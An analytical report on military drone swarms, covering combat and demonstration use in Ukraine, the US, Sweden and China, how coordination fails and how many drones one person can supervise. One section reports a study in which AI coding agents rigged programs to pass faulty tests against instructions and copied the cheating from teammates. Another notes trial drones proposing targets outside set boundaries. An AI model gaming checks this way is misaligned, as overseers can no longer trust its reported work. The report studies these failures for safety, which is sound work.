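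The planning-only limit would allow only central planning from outside the group, but a group can use more than one coordination method in the same mission. The drones might take orders from the ground while the radio link holds and assign tasks among themselves by auction when it drops. An inspector who watched them only while the link held would see no violation.

### Combat use in Ukraine

The clearest public account of drones coordinating in combat concerns Swarmer's software. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a typical group of three drones. One does reconnaissance, and the other two may each carry up to 25 small bombs. The crew consists of an operator, a planner and a navigator.

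The operator sets the search zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission. The drones decide when each bomber will act, based on its distance from the target and its remaining battery and bombs. They also find their own way to the target, keeping apart so that the enemy doesn't have one large group to aim at. Drones that bid for tasks would use figures like these, but a lead drone or a central program could make the same choice from them.

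A person picks every target, but the planning-only limit would still forbid the way these drones divide the work. A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the system more than a hundred times said, "You set the target and they do the rest." Beyond dividing the work, the drones also largely decide when to stop an attack the operator has started, because they continue until their software recognises the target as destroyed. The operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, to make enemy interference harder, so an order to abort may have to wait for most of a minute.

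Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones, had tested it with up to 25, and was preparing a test with 100, but combat missions usually involved three. Fink and Westlake, who write that they develop such systems themselves, say the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Swarmer, which is listed on the Nasdaq, gives the same total. The total does not show how many of those missions involved drones that coordinated with each other, and some may have involved a single drone with navigation assistance.

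*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, gives a more cautious account. It describes Ukrainian swarming around the end of 2024 as small experiments and reports that nobody had yet developed groups that communicate, decide and adapt together. People made the decisions to engage. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and small drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. The later reports about Swarmer are compatible with this, because three drones that choose the order of an attack are a swarm in the sense used here but are far from the large groups that armies want.

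CSIS also found that the biggest gains came from software that helps a single drone. Autonomous navigation raised the share of strikes that hit their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and reduced the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The planning-only limit would not affect this software.

Auterion is an American company whose software runs on many kinds of drone. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an article by Katrina Manson, reports chief executive Lorenz Meier's count of 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine with the company's technology, including hundreds in which AI helped to identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said he could not comment on the AI-assisted strikes. According to the same article, however, Auterion's drones in Ukraine act alone. The company's work with groups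 of drones has taken place at demonstrations.

Ukraine also uses tools that let one person handle several drones, with little sign that the drones coordinate with each other. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system for carrying cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system computes collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly to the destination without GPS, which the enemy can jam. The operator sees them all in one interface, switches between them with a click, and takes manual control in the final minutes.

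In that arrangement, a person chooses the destination and completes each delivery, software plans the routes, and the drones follow them. The planning-only limit would allow this if the operator approved the routes before launch and the drones kept to them. The ministry says the "Da Vinci Wolves" battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry has an interest in promoting the technology and gives no count of the deliveries, but the claim is plausible because a pilot who doesn't have to fly the long middle part of each trip can manage more trips.

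The same shortage of people affects bombing. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns one operator to a raid of five bombers to save manpower. This does not show that the bombers coordinate, because five drones flying separate planned routes would also need only one operator.

### Auterion's demonstrations

In December 2025, Auterion (2025) announced a demonstration in Munich with eight short-range attack drones and two fixed-wing drones from different manufacturers. Human operators guided them using the company's swarm software. A test with live explosives followed in Florida on 13 January 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports that one operator used three drones armed with armour-piercing warheads to hit three inflatable tanks at the same time.

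Auterion, the company that demonstrated the swarm in Florida, states in Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while software handled navigation, formation and guidance. If so, a person allocated the tasks, and the drones coordinated mostly to fly together and time the strikes.

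Manson's article describes a later demonstration on a farm in Maryland. Five quadcopters rose from a field of young corn and formed a V. A working British tank from the Cold War stood at the far end. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed, selected five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed a button. From then on, the drones flew themselves. Each kept its own patch in view and would have followed it if the tank had moved. The drones, carrying chalk instead of explosives, flew the last 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another.

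The attack itself involved little autonomous coordination, even though the drones took over at the most dramatic moment. The operator had chosen every aim point, and each drone then followed its own patch of the image, much as the drones in Operation Spiderweb did. The V formation required some coordination, as did the staggered impacts, unless someone had set their order beforehand. It would matter for the planning-only limit whether the operator's controller matched the five drones to the five patches or the drones did it among themselves.

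According to Manson, Auterion has also controlled two groups of eleven drones at once. Meier says a human commander currently always checks a target that AI has found before a drone strikes it, though the technology could already work without that check. He thinks whether to remove the check is a political decision, and he doesn't want the company to take part in the debate.

Auterion is one of 27 companies in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition to develop autonomous swarms. A defence official described the human role in its trials as "on the loop", meaning that drones may find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirms the choice. In June 2026, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. The commanders rejected those targets. The official thought the software had fallen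 back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

This was a recognition mistake that a single drone could also make, so it isn't evidence about coordination. But the drones did propose targets outside the boundary people had set, and the commanders had to catch this themselves.

### Two Swedish programmes

In January 2025, Sweden announced a drone swarm for its armed forces, intended for intelligence and surveillance. The aerospace company Saab developed the control software with the military and two government agencies. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a video of ten quadcopters taking off and sending back pictures from above snowy forests. According to Saab, the drones in a group can carry different sensors, payloads and radios, and a single operator can assign tasks to one or more groups, for instance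 from a mobile phone.

A person therefore decides what the group should do. The software presumably decides which drone does which part, since assigning a task to a group would otherwise save the operator little work, but it is unclear from the public descriptions whether this happens on the ground or among the drones. The planning-only limit would allow software on the ground to divide the work but forbid the drones from dividing it among themselves, even though the operator would press the same buttons in both cases.

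heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab* gives a figure of 100 drones controlled by one soldier, but the video showed ten. Sweden developed the system in twelve months instead of the usual five years and planned to supply it to its army by the end of the year. At the time, heise online noted that the system's readiness for real scenarios still needed to be verified.

The other Swedish case is the strike drone that relied on a map drawn by a person. In January 2026 it flew over a test range at Karlskoga, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. People defined the mission, set its limits and started it, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of Amir's article. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. The drone made the remaining decisions, including which target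 to attack.

According to Scaleout, which supplied the onboard AI, a weighted formula ranks everything the camera has detected, and the ranking changes as new detections arrive. The drone flies towards the top-ranked object. If it loses sight of the object, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking. In field tests, the system located targets to within one or two metres.

Accounts of the test differ. Scaleout describes a drone with no network connection, whereas InternetUA reports that the team maintained a link throughout. Both may be right if the link was there for safety and the drone did not use it to choose its target. But a test with a working link and a pilot on standby is weaker evidence of how the drone would perform without either.

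Scaleout tested the system on a single aircraft. It describes having drones divide search areas and hand over targets to each other as the logical next step. The limit restricting AI to mission and route planning would apply only at that stage.

### China's Atlas and the American base-security request

Chinese state media have promoted a vehicle-launched swarm system called Atlas. Promotional footage can show that drones take off and fly together, but it is poor evidence of who assigned their tasks. Atlas should therefore be classed as a demonstration, and it remains unclear which decisions its operators make and which they leave to the drones.

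The US Air Force's swarm for protecting bases is at an even earlier stage. In September 2026 it was a request to companies, with a deadline of 21 October. According to Defense News' *US Air Force seeks rapidly deployable drone swarms for base security* (2026), cargo planes would carry the drones to a base and release them to form up and patrol the perimeter. The companies would have to show that the swarm can "autonomously monitor and defend a designated perimeter" with onboard cameras and heat sensors.

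People would choose the base and draw the perimeter, and the drones would run the patrol. "Defend" could mean raising an alarm, ramming an intruding drone or firing on a person at the fence, and Defense News does not report who would make the most important decision, whether to authorise force. The Air Force also suggests using the same technology for border surveillance and for finding survivors after natural disasters, where the drones would divide and redivide an area much as A and C might, without weapons.

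The Air Force says the private sector has already established the scientific and technical merit of coordinating several drones with AI, so its request skips the usual first phase, in which companies show that an idea is feasible. But a few weeks earlier, the Swarm Forge official told Manson that the Pentagon had not yet found a company that could do everything it needed, and that it was still hard to give combat drones enough computing power to run the AI. Someone at another company in the competition told her that the radio links were difficult to get right.

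## How coordination among drones fails

A drone flying alone can mistake a trawler for a minelayer, lose its radio link or crash. Drones that coordinate can also pass a mistake from one to the next or split into groups that duplicate each other's work. Comparing them with a single drone shows what the group adds to the risk. The planning-only limit would not remove all of that added risk, because drones that follow a fixed plan side by side share some of the same faults.

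### Shared errors

Suppose ten drones each decide whether a boat is the minelayer, and each is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, meaning that one drone's mistake doesn't change the chance that another is wrong, the expected number of wrong drones is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The chance that at least one is wrong is 18 per cent ($1 - 0.98^{10}$), and the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in $10^{17}$ ($0.02^{10}$).

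If instead one drone identifies the boat and the other nine accept its label, the expected number of wrong drones is still 0.2, but all ten are wrong in 2 per cent of cases and none are wrong in the rest. If the drones only take photographs, this is an improvement, since far fewer missions contain any error. If each carries a missile, it can be much worse, because a mistake that would have sent one drone after a trawler can now send ten, and no drone has a different label that might alert the operator.

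If the drones voted instead and their errors were independent, six or more of the ten would be wrong only about once in 80 million decisions, far less often than a single drone. But ten drones of the same type usually run the same recognition software and may be looking through the same haze. If earlier training caused the mistake with the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trials, drones with the same training would tend to make it together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which is about AI agents rather than drones, points out that a vote can't remove a shared failure when every voter uses the same faulty evidence.

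Separately written programs can still fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Twenty-four of the programs had faults, and they failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a repeat with 48 AI-written programs also found substantial shared failures. Buying recognition software from several suppliers would therefore help, but less than the calculation suggests.

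The planning-only limit would not prevent shared recognition errors. Ten drones on fixed routes with the same software could still misidentify the same boat, and a central computer that sent one label to all ten would have the same 2 per cent chance of sending them all the wrong one. The limit would stop the drone that made the mistake from redirecting the other nine, which would stay on their approved routes unless a person agreed to send them after the trawler.

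Drones that exchange estimates can also count the same sighting more than once and so underestimate their error. Suppose drone A estimates the boat's position with a typical error of 100 metres and sends the estimate to drone C, which includes it in its own report and sends it back. If A treats the report as a new sighting, it merges the two as if they were independent. This halves the calculated variance (the square of the typical error), so the error appears to fall to 71 metres. After another round it appears to be 58 metres, although no drone has looked at the boat again. If the operator has told the group to raise the alarm once the error is below 75 metres, this repetition alone could trigger the alarm.

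*Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) calls this "rumor propagation" or double counting. An echo is only one cause, because *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that two drones that start from the same map also have related errors, even if neither has heard from the other.

A common remedy is covariance intersection, which *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses for drones that track obstacles at sea. For a single quantity with variances $P_A$ and $P_C$, it sets the combined variance $P$ by

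$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_A} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_C},$$

where $\omega$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If both variances are 1, the result is 1 whatever the weight, whereas treating the estimates as independent gives one half. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses this example to show that the method claims no extra precision when nobody knows how the two estimates are related. The drawback is that if drone C really had seen the boat for itself, the method would waste a real improvement. Funk and colleagues found that it is often too cautious for this reason.

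### Testing a group

A drone might have five modes: taking off, searching, following a boat, returning and landing. A tester could try all five in an afternoon. But ten such drones have

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

joint states, meaning combinations of modes, before anyone counts the wind, the light or what the boat is doing. At one minute per test, trying each combination once would take more than 18 years.

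That number would fall to 1,001 if the drones were interchangeable, because only how many were in each mode would matter. But drones in flight are rarely interchangeable, because the one nearest a gap matters more than the one twenty kilometres away. The order in which they change modes can also matter, which adds more cases.

Ten drones on a fixed plan have as many joint states as ten that coordinate, but a tester can ignore most of them. Apart from avoiding collisions, drone 3 does the same thing whatever mode drone 7 is in, so the tester can check each drone's five modes separately, for a total of fifty cases. Once the drones coordinate, what drone 3 does depends on the others, so the tester has to check them together.

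Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, writes that verifying that every drone in a swarm meets its specification does not verify the swarm as a whole. This is because a swarm can show emergent behaviour, a pattern that nobody programmed into any of the drones and that arises from how they respond to one another and to their surroundings. One example is a flock that holds together under the three movement rules.

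Emergent behaviour can also be useless. Suppose drones A and C are waiting some distance from area 2. Every two minutes they compare batteries, and the one with more charge goes to search the area. Flying there, into the wind, uses 4 points of charge every two minutes, while waiting or flying back uses 1. A starts with 50 points and C with 52, so C sets off. Two minutes later A has 49 and C has 48, so A takes over and C turns back. Two minutes after that A has 45 and C has 47, so C takes over again. If area 2 is more than two minutes away, neither drone reaches it.

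Both drones have obeyed a sensible rule, and testing either one alone would reveal no fault. Once someone has seen the problem, it is easy to fix, for example by having the drones hand over the task only when their batteries differ by, say, ten points. Finding such problems before a mission is harder. Verbruggen notes that most swarm tests take place in simulations or tidy laboratories, without the disturbances that cause much of the unpredictability. She adds that errors are hard to recreate afterwards, though she does not think verification is impossible in principle. Wood and colleagues also worry that a swarm's joint "reasoning" may be so unfamiliar that people cannot work out what to change after a failure.

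Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have studied the problem for at least a decade. *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes* (Revill, 2016) modelled swarms to reveal failures during design. *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix* (Giammarco, 2022) argued that engineers regularly underestimate how many behaviours a complex system can produce, because their tools are biased towards behaviours they know and want.

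In more recent work at the school, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) point out that military requirements usually state what a system must do, such as detect a certain share of mines. They want programmes to give equal weight to "negative requirements", which state what a system must never do, such as attack a forbidden type of target or enter a region without authorisation. Each prohibition should correspond to a particular hazard, law or ethical limit, and engineers should retest it whenever they retrain the AI.

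Engineers can test how well a vehicle finds mines by counting how many it finds, but to show that it will not enter a forbidden area, they have to put it in many situations where it might, including some with deliberately broken sensors or links. No number of tests can cover every situation, so Fasano and Silva also propose a separate program, which they call a sidecar, to run beside the mission software and block any action that breaks a prohibition. It would keep working when the vehicle had lost contact with people. Ideally a different contractor would write it, so that the company paid for performance does not also control the limits.

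Fasano and Silva studied military management of undersea vehicles, not swarms, and they did not build or test the sidecar. For groups, the idea should work best with prohibitions that each drone can check by itself. If a reliable program on every drone keeps it out of the airspace over the fishing village, no combination of modes can put the group there, and nobody has to test all 9,765,625 combinations. A rule such as "never have more than two drones within a kilometre of the village" is harder to enforce, because whether a drone may approach depends on where the others are, and a drone that has lost contact with them lacks that information.

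### Lost links and split groups

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequencies that drones use, so their receivers cannot pick out the signal. A drone flying alone loses contact with its operator. Drones in a coordinating group can also lose contact with each other, which they rely on to divide the work.

In the coastal search, six camera drones fly in a line, and each might pass messages only to the drones on either side, which makes five links. If each link has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is $0.95^5$, or about 77 per cent, so there is about a 23 per cent chance that the group splits. Links that skip over a drone would lower the risk. But a jammer tends to knock out neighbouring links at once, so the failures are not independent, and a backup link may fail along with the one it was meant to replace.

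If the line breaks between drones 3 and 4, each half stops receiving the other's signals and cannot determine whether those drones have crashed or are only out of contact. If the rule is to cover for missing drones, each half divides the whole sixty kilometres among its three drones. Every drone then has twenty kilometres to search instead of ten, both halves search every beach, and the group may not finish by ten o'clock.

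The two halves also collect different information. If drone 5 gets a closer look at a grey hull and identifies it as a trawler, only drones 4 and 6 receive the update. Drone 2 still lists the boat as a suspect and may leave its stretch of coast to follow it. When the link returns, the group must reconcile two lists of sightings and two divisions of the coast.

Operators can make this worse by trying to help. Verbruggen explains that a swarm needs time to settle after each command, and that repeated orders to regroup can break up a swarm that has partly split. Sometimes it is better to wait, though that is hard to do while watching the drones scatter.

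Designers therefore have to decide before launch what a drone will do when it loses contact. The usual choices are to return, loiter or continue. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for search-and-rescue swarms in which a drone returns to base if it has received no signal from the swarm for a set time or the signal is too weak. Returning is safe for one drone, but it ends that drone's part of the search. If jamming cuts off the whole group, the drones may all arrive at the ship together while unable to exchange positions. Loitering gives the link time to come back but drains the battery. Continuing gets the work done, but the drone acts on old information and will not respond to an order to stop, which makes this the most dangerous choice for an armed drone on its way to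 a target.

A group on a fixed plan faces the same choices but loses less when the link is jammed. Drone 3 can stay out of drone 4's stretch without a message from it, because the plan divided the coast before launch. If the drones continue, their routes remain consistent with each other throughout the jamming, and the operator has a good idea of where they should be. The plan's weakness is that drone 3 will stay out of drone 4's stretch even if drone 4 has crashed.

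So jamming tends to leave gaps in the work of a group that follows a plan. A group that coordinates itself may fill those gaps, but do some of the work twice or act on conflicting information. In a search, a gap is probably the more serious failure, since the boat could be in it. With armed drones, conflicting information is more dangerous, because if only half the group receives the operator's order to call off an attack, the other half may carry on with it. Verbruggen describes a similar trade-off among swarms. Those without a leader withstand disrupted communications best, but they are less predictable than centrally controlled ones.

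### False data from inside the group

In a group of drones that set their heading by consensus, a single drone that never updates its own heading can pull the whole group off course. That drone need not be hostile, since a stuck compass would have the same effect. If the drone were flying alone, the fault would send only that drone off course.

*Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy in which each drone ignores the most extreme values it receives. The designers choose a number $F$, the maximum number of bad drones they expect. In every round, a drone discards up to $F$ of the highest values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest values below its own, then averages the rest with its own value.

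For example, a drone with a heading of 30 degrees might receive headings of 28, 29, 31 and 90 from its neighbours. A plain average of all five is 41.6, which is well off course. With $F = 1$, the drone discards 28 and 90 and averages 29, 30 and 31 to get 30, without having to identify the faulty neighbour. Discarding the valid 28 has little effect on the average when the working drones have similar headings.

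The method works only if the drones have enough of the right links. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate sets of drones within it, at least one set contains a drone with at least $r$ neighbours outside its own set. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), $(2F+1)$-robustness is sufficient when no drone has more than $F$ bad neighbours, so a 3-robust network can tolerate one bad neighbour per drone. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that a related condition, $(F+1, F+1)$-robustness, is both necessary and sufficient when the whole group has at most $F$ bad drones.

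Many links do not guarantee this. For example, there might be two clusters of five drones, with each drone linked to the other four in its cluster and to one drone in the other cluster. If one cluster is heading at 0 degrees and the other at 60, then with $F = 1$ every drone discards the single value from the other cluster as extreme. The clusters never agree, even though all ten drones are working correctly.

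Saulnier and colleagues consider it impractical to check whether a moving team's network is robust enough, because the check is laborious and the links keep changing. They proved that a team can always reject one bad drone if each drone communicates with those whose territories border its own, which is a common arrangement. Adding links to the neighbours' neighbours raises that to two. But the extra links made the outcome worse in a simulation of 100 robots with two bad ones, when $F$ was only 1. The honest robots settled on a safe value with the original links. With the extra links, more robots received values from both bad robots, and the honest robots drifted towards a value sent by one of them.

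"Safe" here also means only that the final value lies between the lowest and highest values the honest drones started with. If they all started with the same wrong map, they will agree on a wrong answer.

Drones that explore a building together share maps, and discarding extremes doesn't make sense for a map as it does for a single number. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of eight drones. Without an attacker, the drones explored 99.8 per cent of the space. When one compromised drone posed as several extra teammates and sent false data, up to 25 per cent was left unexplored on average, and 45 per cent in offices. The drones stopped early because their maps showed nothing left to explore. No drone crashed and no message went missing, so the mission would have seemed to end normally.

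When each drone checked the maps it received against its own sensor data, exploration recovered to more than 99 per cent. Removing all the false walls from the maps required stricter checks, including ignoring any teammate that no drone had physically seen, and some false data remained when two compromised drones worked together. With no attacker present, the strictest of these checks raised the time to explore 90 per cent of the space from 134 to 155 seconds, a modest delay, at least in a simulation where every drone always knew its exact position.

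Drones on a fixed plan can't be deceived this way, because none changes its route based on what another drone reports. But they all depend on the computer that made the plan, and an attacker who corrupted it could misdirect them all. The attacker would face one well-guarded target on the ship instead of eight small ones in the air. Which approach is safer depends on how well the navy protects its ship's computers.

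### Cheating that spreads among software agents

If language models coordinate the drones, cheating may spread among them as well as false data. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents worked on programming problems and did not control drones. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to rig their programs to pass it. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

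With the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94 per cent cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw these cheats still cheated themselves. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

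Some of the results are more reassuring. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in the networks from 30 to 12 per cent after three rounds, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, so cheating is not inevitable when agents work together. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it remains unclear how often one would arise in practice.

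Drones that follow movement rules or hold auctions do not pick up habits from each other, so the findings do not apply to them. The findings are more relevant to systems like Scout AI's, in which language models on the vehicles take on parts of a mission. Such models might share a log of finished tasks, and an automatic check might accept a stretch of coast as "searched" after one fast pass at high altitude. Models on other drones could then start doing the same. This is a guess by analogy, and nobody appears to have tested it. The findings are still a reason to test models in groups, because the same model with the same instructions behaved very differently alone and with others.

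The planning-only limit would stop such a habit from changing what drones do in flight, but a team of AI agents could still plan the mission on the ground and pick up shortcuts from one another. The person who approves the plan protects against this, provided they check more than whether an automatic test has passed.

### When a group is safer

Coordination can also prevent failures. If a drone has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down during a mission, a mission that depends on it fails one time in ten. If any of three drones could finish the job, and their breakdowns are independent, all three fail only one time in a thousand. The benefit is smaller when one cause can disable all the drones. If icing brings down the whole group in 2 per cent of missions, adding spare drones can't reduce the risk of failure below 2 per cent.

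Spare drones help only if they receive a signal that they are needed. Giacomossi and colleagues note that when a drone in a search makes an emergency landing under conventional safety designs, the other drones get no alert and its area goes unsearched. In their design, a separate monitor on each drone checks its motors, battery, navigation and radio, and reports each system as normal, degraded or failed. The other drones then take over the affected drone's tasks. The monitor runs on its own hardware so that a fault in the coordination software cannot disable it, and it limits what that software can make the drone do.

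They rank the hazards of such a search by how rare each would have to be. An uncontrolled crash of one drone should happen less than once in ten million flight hours. A collision of several drones, or someone seizing control of the swarm, should happen less than once in a billion. Failing to find the missing person may happen up to once in a thousand hours. Coordination therefore reduces one of the least severe hazards but may add to the two most severe. This makes the monitor especially important, and they calculate that it would have to catch more than 99.91 per cent of flight-critical faults. The design has not been built, and no group of drones has flown with it.

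A larger group can also tolerate more faulty members. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), robots reach agreement by a method that works even if up to a third of them are faulty, so a swarm of 12 can tolerate 4 faulty robots and a swarm of 48 can tolerate 16. Attacks by one or two robots delayed agreement by less than half the usual time and did not change the outcome. But in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), a swarm that voted out bad robots while new ones kept arriving also removed many honest ones.

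A fixed plan has none of these defences once the drones have left. Under reading (b) of the limit, the ship's computer proposes a repair and the operator approves it. This provides most of the benefit of self-repair as long as the radio works and a short delay does no harm.

The case for letting drones repair the plan themselves is therefore strongest when the link is down and the work is urgent, as in a search for a swimmer in cold water. If the drones divide the area badly, the worst result is usually that two of them search the same patch of sea while another patch goes unwatched, and keeping to the old plan would have left a gap anyway. If the same drones carried weapons, the software that sends a second drone to a neglected patch could also send a second missile.

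## How many drones one person can supervise

An operator could stop that second missile by noticing in time that a drone had turned. They would probably notice with three drones on the screen, but with a hundred they might well be looking at something else. The planning-only limit depends on this kind of attention because a person has to approve the plans. The main alternative, in which a person supervises a group of drones that coordinate themselves, also depends on it.

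### The arithmetic of attention

Engineers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a figure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right. The number of robots is then

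$$N = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

If each drone can safely fly for 100 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, the operator can attend to five other drones in the meantime, so one person can supervise six.

This assumes that the drones take turns. In practice two may need help at once, and one has to wait. A drone also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the interaction time:

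$$N = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1.$$

With 30 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 100 divided by 50, plus 1, and the answer falls from 6 to 3.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea in a simulation where each operator supervised four aircraft attacking air defences. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Under management by exception, where the software acts by itself and the operator steps in only when something seems wrong, capacity was still 36 per cent lower than the simple formula predicted. This approach should remove most of the queue, but someone still has to notice the exception.

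Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, six drones would keep the operator busy all the time, and four would keep them busy two thirds of the time.

Neglect time also depends on the surroundings and the operator. Olsen and Goodrich point out that it gets shorter when there are more obstacles, and that operators who distrust a robot intervene sooner. If researchers measure neglect time by watching when people intervene, an operator who trusts the drones too much will appear able to supervise more of them.

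The results vary widely by task. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out (the number of robots one person can control) of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan and 2.30 for one that could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier simulated search in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

### Commanding the group as a unit

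An operator can supervise more drones than this arithmetic allows by giving orders to groups. If a group of twenty drones needs no more attention than a single drone, an operator who could handle six drones can handle six groups, or 120 drones. The Pentagon's $100 million contest for fleet software relies on the same idea.

But something has to deal with each drone's problems. In the example, each drone needs help once every two minutes, so a group of twenty that passed every problem to the operator would need help every six seconds. Either the drones must solve most problems among themselves, which the planning-only limit forbids, or a computer outside the group must solve them, which only reading (c) of the limit allows without approval.

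Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of each robot in a swarm impossible and counterproductive, and describe five other ways to command one. In the coastal search, the operator could give a simple order, such as "photograph this beach", or state an aim, such as keeping the minelayer in the bay, and leave the drones to work out how. The operator could also switch the group between programmed behaviours, such as searching and tracking, approve or reject plans that the drones propose, as in the CODE programme, or set only the area and the time, as with the Perdix "box". Approving proposals is closest to reading (b). Stating an aim is furthest from it, because the drones would have to divide the work themselves.

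How an order reaches the drones is a separate design choice. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish four architectures:

| Architecture | What happens to the operator's order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One robot receives it and gives each of the others a task | Losing that robot can cripple the group |
| Hierarchical | Several "squad leaders" receive it and instruct their squads | Orders take longer to spread as the group grows |
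| Ensemble-level | Every robot receives it and works out its own part | The group's actions are hard to predict |
| Behavioural | Every robot receives it and runs a program from its library | The library may have nothing for an unexpected situation |

According to a theoretical comparison, no architecture is at once predictable, fast, resilient and easy to influence during a mission.

An operator who commands drones as a group also sees the group in summary, which can hide problems with individual drones. An average battery level of 60 per cent could mean that every drone is at 60, or that half are full and half are at 20 and about to turn back. A display could flag the low batteries, but it can flag only the problems its designers anticipated.

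### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports workload measurements for two people who took turns commanding a mixed group of small aircraft and ground robots at an army training town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The group had to gather intelligence around the town, then find and secure a valuable target. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the robots directly.

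Commanders seldom had to steer individual vehicles. They loaded a plan the team had written beforehand, started its phases one by one, and added orders such as surveying a building. A central program, the dispatcher, could choose which vehicles to send, and each vehicle then found its own path. Much of this would satisfy reading (c) of the planning-only limit, because the dispatcher was not aboard any vehicle. Vehicles could also replace one another when a battery ran low, but the limit would allow this only if the dispatcher ordered the swap.

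Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and noise, and counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Across twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1 per cent) reached that level. The share rose to 16.2 per cent during a 35-minute period when important visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many robots moving as possible.

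The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the radio network kept failing as the commander tried to send orders to only 30 simulated vehicles. The commanders' accounts also suggest that faults were harder to handle than large numbers of vehicles. One felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles. It might have launched real drones near the safety crew when only simulated ones were supposed to move, so the commander had to select the vehicles one at a time. On another occasion, the commander said the team was "flying blind" because it kept assigning tasks while the positions on the display were at least half a minute old.

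Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 vehicles, but their evidence is a little weaker than that suggests. On the main days, the group had between 81 and 93 real vehicles and made up the rest with simulated ones. On the day of the visit, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, over a two-hour shift. The largest deployment, with 140 real vehicles at the launch area, had two commanders. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and told the commander what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

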